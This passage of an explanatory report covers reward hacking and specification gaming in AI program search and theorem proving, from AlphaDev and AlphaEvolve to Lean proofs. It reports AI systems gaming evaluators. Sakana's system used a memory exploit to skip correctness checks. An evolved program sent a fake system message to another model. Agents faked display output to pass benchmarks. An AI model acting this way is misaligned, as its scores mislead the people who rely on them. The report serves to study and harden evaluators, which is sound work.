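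STOKE's designers solved both problems by making correctness a hard requirement for the final result. When a candidate passes every test, the theorem prover compares it with the original on all possible inputs. If they differ, the prover supplies an input that shows the difference, and STOKE adds that input to the tests.

The test score did lead the search towards one useless program. In one benchmark, the task was to round a number up to the next power of two. A power of two contains a single 1 in binary, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong on each test. STOKE failed to build a correct program from scratch for this benchmark and two similar ones. It could still improve the original programs step by step, and it never accepted the program that returns zero as correct, because eq was not zero.

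The speed estimate is also a proxy, since modern processors can run several instructions at once. STOKE corrects for this at the end by timing the best-scoring candidates and returning the fastest. For a multiplication routine from the encryption library OpenSSL, it found a program 1.6 times as fast as the fully optimized output of the compiler gcc, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. But STOKE could not optimize whole loops, and gcc did better on a program that steps through a list.

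### Choosing only among safe changes

Engineers can also let an optimizer choose only among changes that are known to be safe. One such change is inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This avoids the cost of the call and may allow further simplifications, but each copy takes up space. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, trained a neural network to decide when to inline in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Their ideal reward for each inlining is the number of bytes saved:

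caller's size before − caller's size after + size of the inlined function, if the compiler can then delete the original

Suppose inlining a 40-byte function makes its caller grow from 200 to 230 bytes. If nothing else calls the function, the compiler can delete the original, and the reward is 200 − 230 + 40 = 10. If other code still uses it, the reward is −30.

The network made programs up to 7 percent smaller than LLVM's own size-saving setting did. The network decides only whether to inline, and the existing hand-written code carries out the change. In the paper's words, "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". A bad choice makes the program larger or slower than it could have been, but doesn't change its results.

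*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the neural network with ordinary C++ code written by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and revise programs. LLVM checks whether each inlining is legal before consulting the new code. The new code reduced the size of more than ten of Google's programs by an average of 8.79 percent, about the same as the neural network's 8.52 percent. It has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's hand-written version, although that version has to serve more purposes.

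The neural network's training signal had been the size of separately compiled pieces of a program. Chen and colleagues instead measured the finished program, which is much closer to what users care about.

Speed was harder to improve. When the search started from a rule that never inlined anything, it stopped improving while its programs were still about 2.4 percent slower than LLVM's. A stronger language model also failed to beat LLVM from that starting point, and did so only when it started from the earlier model's best code. The attempts that failed to beat LLVM still produced correct programs.

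### AlphaDev's assembly game

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system based on AlphaZero, has much more freedom because it writes whole programs from scratch. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues used it mainly to write routines that sort three, four or five numbers (*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Programs that sort long lists call these short routines many times.

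AlphaDev treats the task as a single-player game in which each turn adds one assembly instruction, a basic processor operation such as copying or comparing two values. Its input is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running that program on the test inputs. The reward has one part for correct outputs and another for speed, based on either the program's length or its measured running time. As in AlphaZero, a neural network guides a tree search, but AlphaDev's network predicts correctness and speed separately. Because of these predictions, AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated.

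| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

Mankowitz and colleagues measured how good a proxy program length is for running time. Routines that sort a fixed number of values run every instruction in order, and their length and running time had a correlation of at least 0.98. Routines that sort a variable number of values contain branches, which skip some instructions depending on the input. Their correlation was 0.65 for up to three values, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, which means that shorter programs for up to five values tended to be slower.

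The team therefore rewarded measured time for these routines, and AlphaDev found versions 4 to 6 percent faster than the human benchmarks. An optimizer rewarded only for short programs would have missed AlphaDev's solution to a programming-contest problem. That solution had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human one, but ran faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

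AlphaDev saved an instruction in sort 3 with a change the team calls the swap move. The last part of the standard method receives three numbers, A, B and C, and computes the smallest of them. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's version computes only the smaller of A and B. Without that earlier step, the shortcut can give a wrong result, such as returning 2, 2 and 3 when given 3, 2 and 1. The programmer Justine (2023) saw the fragment put 2 before 1 and joked that DeepMind must be trolling, then found a comment in the published code that states the assumption about B and C.

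### How the team checked the sorts

For the fixed sorts, testing amounted to a proof. The programs only copy and compare numbers, so their behavior depends on the relative order of the inputs, not their values. Three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties, so a program that handles all 13 can sort any three numbers. There are 75 orders for four numbers and 541 for five, which a computer can still check quickly.

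Seven numbers can be ordered in 47,293 ways, counting ties, and checking them all for every candidate would be too slow. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps. A classic theorem shows that such a network sorts every input correctly if it sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, which would reduce the 47,293 tests to 128.

But the theorem does not hold for all assembly programs. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that correctly sorts every sequence of four zeros and ones, but given 4, 3, 2, 1, it returns 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1 and duplicating the 2. It is two instructions shorter than the best correct program AlphaDev found, so if the team had adopted the shortcut as it stood, this program would have earned a higher reward than any correct one. Instead, they worked out which programs the theorem covers, proved it for those, and restricted the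 search to them.

The evidence is weaker for VarInt, a routine that unpacks numbers from a compressed format. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human benchmark, but the reward for correctness was based on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common cases. Nobody has reported an error in it, but passing 80 tests proves little about other inputs. AI-written code for graphics chips often has the same problem.

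The team also overstated one result when they reported that an exhaustive search had proved no program for sort 3 could have fewer than 17 instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gives one with 14 instructions, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which has no branches but looks up positions in a table. The proof presumably covered only the instructions that AlphaDev was allowed to use. Neri also timed a simple C version of sort 3, which was between 6 and 29 percent faster than AlphaDev's even though it compiled to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's.

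The task also did not need AlphaDev's computing power. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2025) report that their more systematic search, run on an ordinary notebook computer, was about 100 times faster than AlphaDev at finding sorting routines. These results weaken the case that AlphaDev is an exceptional optimizer, but they do not show any perverse behavior.

### Speedups in the C++ library

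AlphaDev's routines are now part of libc++, LLVM's version of the standard C++ library. The team translated them from assembly into C++ and submitted them for review. For sort 5 they chose a 43-instruction program over the shortest one, because it translated into faster C++. The project accepted the change in April 2022, according to Klauser (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. The table shows how it affected running time, with negative numbers for faster sorting:

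| Numbers sorted | Intel, integers | ARM, integers | AMD, integers | Intel, decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55% | −51% | −60% | −61% |
| 5 | −71% | −61% | −70% | −71% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | No clear change | +1.2% |

The gains are large for very short lists and small for long ones, where the short routines do only a little of the sorting. On the Intel chip, longer lists of decimal numbers took slightly longer to sort than before. The description of the change on LLVM's site presents the new routines as replacement code for sorting integers.

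Mankowitz and colleagues credit the speedup to both the swap move and the absence of branches. The absence of branches probably matters much more, since the swap move saves only one instruction and the human benchmarks for fixed sorts already had no branches. The library's users got what they wanted, but much of the benefit came from replacing older code with a known technique.

### What equivalence leaves out

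An equivalence proof covers only the behavior that the specification defines. The C language leaves some operations undefined, which means that a compiler has no obligations towards a program that performs them. Adding two signed integers is undefined if the sum is too large to store. Consider this function, which reserves space for a message plus 100 extra bytes:

```c
int reserve(int len) {
    if (len + 100 < len)
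        return -1;
    return allocate(len + 100);
}
```

An `int` can usually hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647. If `len` is 2,147,483,600, the sum is too large, and on most processors it wraps around to −2,147,483,596. The programmer expects the second line to catch this, because the result is smaller than `len`.

The compiler may delete the check because it can treat the condition as false in every case. If the sum fits, `len + 100` is larger than `len` and the condition is false. If the sum doesn't fit, the operation is undefined and any result is acceptable. Without the check, the program calls `allocate` with a negative number when the sum doesn't fit. A safe version tests whether `len` is greater than 2,147,483,547 before adding.

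This also limits the guarantee behind learned inlining. Copying a function into its caller gives the compiler more information about both, which may let it delete a check. A different inlining policy can therefore change the results of a program that contains undefined operations, even though every step is legal.

A compiler can delete code that erases secrets even when the program contains no undefined operations. A programmer may overwrite a password with zeros after using it, so that an attacker who later reads the computer's memory won't find it. But if the program never reads that memory again, the zeros don't affect its results, so the compiler can delete the overwriting and the password stays in memory.

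STOKE's definition of equivalence has the same gap. Schkufza and colleagues compare only live outputs, the values that later code may use. If the erased memory is not among them, a version that skips the erasing counts as equivalent and gets a better score because it is faster. This fits Russell's argument about omitted variables, because the score includes speed but not whether the memory is erased.

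Timing is another omission. Suppose a server compares a secret 16-byte code with one sent by a user. If the program stops at the first wrong byte, its running time shows how many bytes were right. An attacker who can measure this needs at most 256 tries per byte, or 4,096 in all, instead of up to 256¹⁶. So cryptographers write constant-time code, which does the same work whatever the secret is. But stopping early gives the same answers and is usually faster, so a compiler may legally turn constant-time code back into code with branches.

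STOKE's OpenSSL code, by contrast, is better for security than gcc's. The gcc version has a branch that skips an addition when there is nothing to carry, so its running time can depend on the numbers it multiplies. STOKE's version has no branches. The security benefit is luck, because STOKE's cost function does not reward steady timing.

Compiler writers reply that their obligation is to follow the language standard. A compiler can't determine which of a programmer's unstated expectations matter, and it could optimize very little if it had to satisfy all of them. Programmers can also state many of these expectations. Compilers such as gcc have an option that makes signed integers wrap around on overflow, and recent versions of the C standard include a function that erases memory and whose calls the compiler must not remove.

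A dispute over libc++ shows both sides of this argument. To sort anything other than plain numbers, a programmer supplies a comparator, a function that determines whether one item comes before another. It has to be consistent, so it can't put an item before itself. A common mistake is to write "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", which breaks this rule. If all the items are equal, a sorting routine that looks for the first item that doesn't come before a given one may then never stop.

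According to the change log of LLVM's sorting code, an optimization unrelated to AlphaDev's left out checks that would have stopped such a search at the end of the list. Programs with inconsistent comparators began to read memory outside their lists, and the developers withdrew the optimization from the LLVM 16 release. In March 2023 the maintainer Louis Dionne added optional checks. Dionne argued that they need not be compulsory, because a consistent comparator is a precondition for sorting. Dionne estimated that 99.9 percent of users had such checks switched off.

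The reply is fair about who broke the rules, but it also means that the written objective is narrower than what many programmers want. Fully checking a comparator would be too slow for normal use, so the developers added only partial checks. Since January 2024, a fast safety mode has caught reads outside the list, and a slower debugging mode has also tested the comparator on up to 100 of the sorted items.

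## Program search scored by automatic evaluators

AlphaEvolve, the Google system that wrote new inlining code for LLVM, also searches for algorithms and mathematical objects. Most of these uses lack LLVM's check that every change is legal, so the results are only as good as the evaluator. AlphaEvolve has produced useful code and new mathematics, but its users report that it often exploited mistakes in their scoring, which they had to fix.

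### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a simple starting program, some advice in plain language and an evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs found so far.
2. A language model reads them, along with the user's advice, and writes changed versions.
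3. The evaluator runs each new program and gives it a score.
4. The programs with the highest scores become the starting point for the next round.

A language model's changes are usually sensible code, so AlphaEvolve needs far fewer attempts than a random search like STOKE's.

FunSearch, Google DeepMind's 2023 predecessor to AlphaEvolve, evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of points with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples, and its evaluator can run for hours.

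For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that searches for a mathematical object, rather than one that builds it directly. Each program had a fixed time to search, such as 100 seconds, and was scored by the best object it found. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates, with many chances to find errors in the scoring.

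### What it has delivered

The mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two.

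One of the improvements is a set of 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. The previous record was 110. A computer can check every group of three points exactly, so nobody has to trust the search that found the set.

Google also uses AlphaEvolve in its own systems and offers it to other companies. The first three results below come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and the rest from an update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

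| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Data center scheduling | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources |
| Matrix multiplication code for Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, another part of AI models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Power grid model | Finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
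| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and the new circuit had to pass correctness checks. By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design TPUs.

Google reported these figures itself, but some come from systems in daily use. The scheduling rule had been running for more than a year when Google announced it. If the rule had only exploited a flaw in a test, its results would probably have disappointed the engineers long before then. Google did not say in its announcements how often engineers had to correct an evaluator, but the mathematicians were more open about this.

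### The "cheating phenomenon"

Georgiev and colleagues report runs in which AlphaEvolve exploited a loophole instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only sample points when a condition had to hold everywhere. For example, the function (x − 0.2)(x − 0.8) is positive at every whole number but equals −0.09 at x = 0.5. An evaluator that tests only whole numbers would accept it as positive everywhere.

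The team had a similar problem on its first attempt. The score depended on integrals, which the evaluator could only approximate, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that earned an impossibly high score because the approximation was inaccurate for it. The researchers later had more success on similar problems when they allowed only step functions with fixed step widths.

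In another experiment, the evolved programs could query a cheaper language model to solve a logic puzzle. One program got a perfect score by sending the model a fake system message containing an order to tell the truth.

A problem about networks shows how a small scoring error can reward the wrong thing. In a very large group of people, the edge density is the share of pairs who are friends, and the triangle density is the share of trios who are all friends with each other. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density.

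If people form two equal teams and each person befriends everyone on the other team but nobody on their own, the edge density is 1/2 and there are no triangles. With three equal teams, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9, or about 0.222.

Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks and plotted each as a point by its edge density and triangle density. They joined neighboring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, where smaller was better. But the true minimum bulges upwards between the two networks above, so a straight line between them passes below it. At an edge density of 0.6, the line's height is 0.133, but no network can have a triangle density below 0.142. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and its area was smaller than the area under the correct curve.

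The repair uses the proven facts that the minimum never falls as the edge density rises and never rises more than three times as fast. The new evaluator therefore draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to its right, then scores the area below all these lines. At an edge density of 0.6, the two-team network gives a limit of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the three-team network gives 0.222, so the evaluator uses 0.222.

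Now add a third network with an edge density of 0.6 and the lowest possible triangle density, 0.142. These are the areas between edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3:

| Scoring method | Two networks | Three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.0185 | 0.0192 |
| Repaired | 0.0288 | 0.0245 |
| Area under the true minimum | 0.0194 | 0.0194 |

Adding a perfect network makes the straight-line score worse, so leaving good answers out can improve it. The repaired score improves when a perfect network is added, and it cannot fall below the true area. Using the repaired score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

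An evaluator can also test too few cases. The last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving one square uncovered in every row and column. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a method that works for grids of any size, but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 2025. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all those sizes, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

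*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a loophole that was harder to anticipate. Geometers remove singularities, such as points where a curve crosses itself, through a series of steps called blow-ups. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for one in a simplified version of a setting where none is known.

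In the first few runs, some programs relied on information accidentally left in the simulator's state, such as a count of the exceptional divisors, which are extra pieces that blow-ups create. This count grows as the process runs, so a program can produce a falling number just by counting down as the count goes up. That number would keep falling even if the process never ended.

Bérczi then limited the programs to a fixed list of measurements of the current singularity and required them to give identical outputs for identical inputs. AlphaEvolve eventually found a function with no violations on 71 test singularities, but Bérczi found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. A later function had no violations on a harder set of 100. It is still a conjecture that this function works more generally. Bérczi reports that redesigning the tests and scoring took more time than any other part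 of the project.

### Sakana's speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses a similar evolutionary loop to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana reported that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. But Sakana had missed a more serious flaw. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined the published kernels noticed that the system had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana confirmed this, said the system could find other exploits too, and apologized.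 It also said it had strengthened the evaluator and would revise its results.

Google and Sakana both used language models to write programs and rewarded the programs for speed. Google had a further check on its 23 percent speedup because it used the kernel to train Gemini, and a kernel that skipped its work would have spoiled the training. Sakana's figures came from in-house tests, and outsiders could not reproduce them. Some of its kernels may have been faster, but the announced speedups were not good evidence of that.

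### Loopholes in tasks for AI agents

The US standards agency NIST warns that AI agents can have even more ways to exploit an evaluator, because they can often run commands and use the internet. The evaluation group METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model gamed its score in 30.4 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

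Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, measured how many tasks have such loopholes. They gave 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks to three leading models and told them to pass without doing the work. The models could not read the evaluators' code, but they found a way to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16 percent.

One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents instead made the computer report the three resolutions without any working display. They found three separate ways to do this, so blocking one would have left the other two open.

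The 16 percent figure is the share of tasks a model can cheat on when someone asks it to, not how often models cheat on their own. METR's figure comes closer to measuring unprompted cheating, but it covers one older model on one set of tasks.

Whether something counts as cheating can also depend on what people want. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. The study found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up 63 percent of its successful bug fixes on a benchmark of real software instead of working them out. A programmer who wants the bug fixed may not mind, but the score is misleading for someone measuring the model's ability.

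### What better evaluators fixed and what they cost

In mathematics, the most reliable fix is an evaluator that never overestimates a candidate's score. Georgiev and colleagues used one to look for the largest sofa that fits through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. It counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. The best design has a volume of at least 1.81, and the researchers estimate its real volume at 1.84. The lower figure is within 2 percent of the estimate and still exceeds the estimated volumes of two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77.

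Exact checks are often slower. For another problem, the team had a quick evaluator that rounded numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. Checking proofs can also take human time. In one project, other AI tools wrote and formally checked a proof for a three-dimensional construction that AlphaEvolve had found, but the proofs for the four- and five-dimensional versions were too hard to formalize, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that mathematics produced by AI always needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it.

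Many problems have several equivalent forms, and a program may do well on only one of them. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), Bérczi therefore scrambled each test case in several ways and usually kept the worst score. This requires several evaluations per test case instead of one.

Random noise causes a similar problem. If 1,000 equally good programs receive scores with random errors of about one point, the top scorer will land more than three points above average by luck alone. Google researchers ran into noisy scores when they used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small programs that monitor a model's internal activity. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they reduced the noise by evaluating each program with several random seeds. Averaging four runs halves the typical error but takes four times as much computing.

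A language model can also look for cheating. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second agent rejects programs that exploit the evaluator. Zhong and colleagues also use models to repair the evaluator. A "hacker" model tries to pass a task without doing it, and a "fixer" model changes the evaluator to block the exploit. A "solver" model then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes.

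They tested the repaired evaluators on KernelBench, which asks for fast kernels, and on Terminal-Bench, which has more varied computer tasks. The attacks and honest attempts below are by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs:

| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
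| Successful attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts accepted | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result is impressive, but the final evaluator rejected every honest attempt until the researchers had the fixer relax two defenses. To save time, they had used a fixed reference program as the solver. That program did not submit its code the way the task instructions show, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking submissions that followed the instructions.

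Loopholes may remain even at 0 percent, since the hacker was still finding new exploits when the process stopped. KernelBench's score is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the new one. A hacker with access to the evaluator's code slowed down the reference program and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. The stronger model never found this trick in 49 attempts without that access.

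On Terminal-Bench, stricter evaluators also rejected honest solutions more often. In one task, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. The check stopped agents from faking a result, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different method.

Some tasks cannot be fixed by changing the evaluator. One asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. In the test environment, an overwritten file leaves the same traces as an ordinary deleted one, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Like the compiler that leaves a password in memory, an agent can skip the overwriting without affecting its score. The benchmark's designers would have to rebuild the test environment to fix this.

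## Theorem proving with a proof checker

The most reliable evaluators for AlphaEvolve never overestimated a candidate's score. A proof checker comes closer to this than almost any other evaluator, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. In 2026, AI systems used one to prove some of the most famous statements in mathematics. Things can still go wrong if the statement is badly written, if other software reports a success the checker never confirmed, or if people wanted more than a proof.

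### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these systems use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, according to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to use Lean is Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement and a proof object. Here is a very small one:

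```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. Here h is a proof of "p and q", a pair containing a proof of p followed by a proof of q. The second line is the proof object, which swaps the two parts of h to give a proof of "q and p".

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, computes what the object proves and compares that with the statement. If someone had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would find a proof of p where a proof of q is required and reject the theorem.

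This works for all of mathematics because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, which *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names as the basis of proof assistants. The correspondence treats each proposition as a type of data and each proof as an item of that type. Checking a proof then means checking types, which takes no mathematical judgment even when the proof is millions of lines long.

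To produce a large proof object, people and AI models almost always write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", and Lean turns these into the object. A mistake in a tactic normally does no harm, because the kernel still checks the resulting object.

A wrong argument can persuade a human referee or a language model acting as a judge, and a strong search for persuasive arguments will find some that are wrong. AlphaFold had a similar weakness, because it gave high confidence to some sequences that don't fold. But a false statement has no valid proof. If Lean's logic is consistent and its kernel has no bugs, a search will never find a proof of a false statement that Lean accepts, however many candidates it tries, so extra search power only helps to find real proofs.

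In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45 percent of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Three papers are too few to prove much, but Lean catches this kind of mistake.

### AlphaProof and the results of 2026

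AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to the proof checker Lean. Its moves are tactics, and its positions are the goals it still has to prove. Lean checks whether a proof is complete, just as the rules of chess determine whether a game is won.

DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, because Lean could still check a proof of it. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and the four solutions together were enough for a silver-medal score.

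By 2026 a general-purpose model did much better. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 a set of Lean tools and let it delegate work to copies of itself. Without extra training, the model proved all six of that year's Olympiad problems and 669 of 672 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark based on a university competition.

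AI systems also produced much longer proofs. In September Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard had also been working on a Lean proof, using a more modern route. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof follows a 1995 account of the original argument and completes a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for proof assistants.

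OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026), the models found the proof on October 18 and formalized it in Lean the next day.

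The largest of these projects covers the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof, by about a hundred mathematicians, fills thousands of journal pages. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) presents a 43.1-million-line version that the company Axiom Math produced with AI agents. The team found a problem in a published argument for one of the main steps and had to use a different argument.

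On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all of the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, which gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

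Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. One day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on the basis of four checks:

1. The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier.
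2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 modules without an error and found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared its main theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted it.

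To be confident in the result, people had to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, not all 17 million lines. On the same day, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written by a human in ordinary prose. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

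### When the statement says something else

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean.

The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats a block of the letters a and b. Its minimal period N is the length of the shortest such block, and N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. For example, the word …aabaabaab… has a minimal period of 3, which is greater than 2¹, so it should have at least one ubiquitous word. The single letter a is ubiquitous because aa, ab and ba all appear.

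The Lean version used two conditions to say that N is the minimal period:

- Shifting the infinite word by N places leaves it unchanged.
- For every whole number N′ smaller than N, shifting it by N′ places changes it.

The second condition should have left out N′ = 0. Shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so no word can satisfy the condition. A model proved the theorem with this argument:

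1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2, so N is at least 3.
2. Since 0 is smaller than N, shifting the word by 0 places changes it.
3. But shifting a word by 0 places doesn't change it, which is a contradiction.
4. Anything follows from a contradiction, so there are at least n ubiquitous words.

The kernel correctly accepted this proof, although the same assumptions would also prove that 1 = 2. Requiring N′ to be greater than 0 fixes the problem, and CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

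Lean's arithmetic can also change the meaning of a statement. When a problem uses only whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0. One problem uses the fact that t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 when t is 2. Lean calculates 4 − 24 as 0 and gets 180, so the formal statement is false.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of five benchmarks, including CombiBench, with 10,318 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a computer could confirm a serious fault, such as a counterexample, contradictory assumptions or an unproved fact that the file declares as an axiom. Half of the 398 were such axioms in a single benchmark. The versions overlap, so the totals count some problems several times and are not error rates.

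Many faulty statements are harder to prove than the intended ones, or impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with confirmed faults and gave them to two provers, which solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Other faults make a problem too easy. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Lean statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. No one noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

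This fits the definition of specification gaming, since the proof was valid but didn't answer the intended question. Still, a surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem is a clear sign that the statement may be wrong, and people can correct a short statement once they know it is.

A statement can also be correct but cover less than readers assume. In a November post quoted in part by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard estimates that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems doesn't state the main theorem of the paper. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never said otherwise.

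### When the software accepts a non-proof

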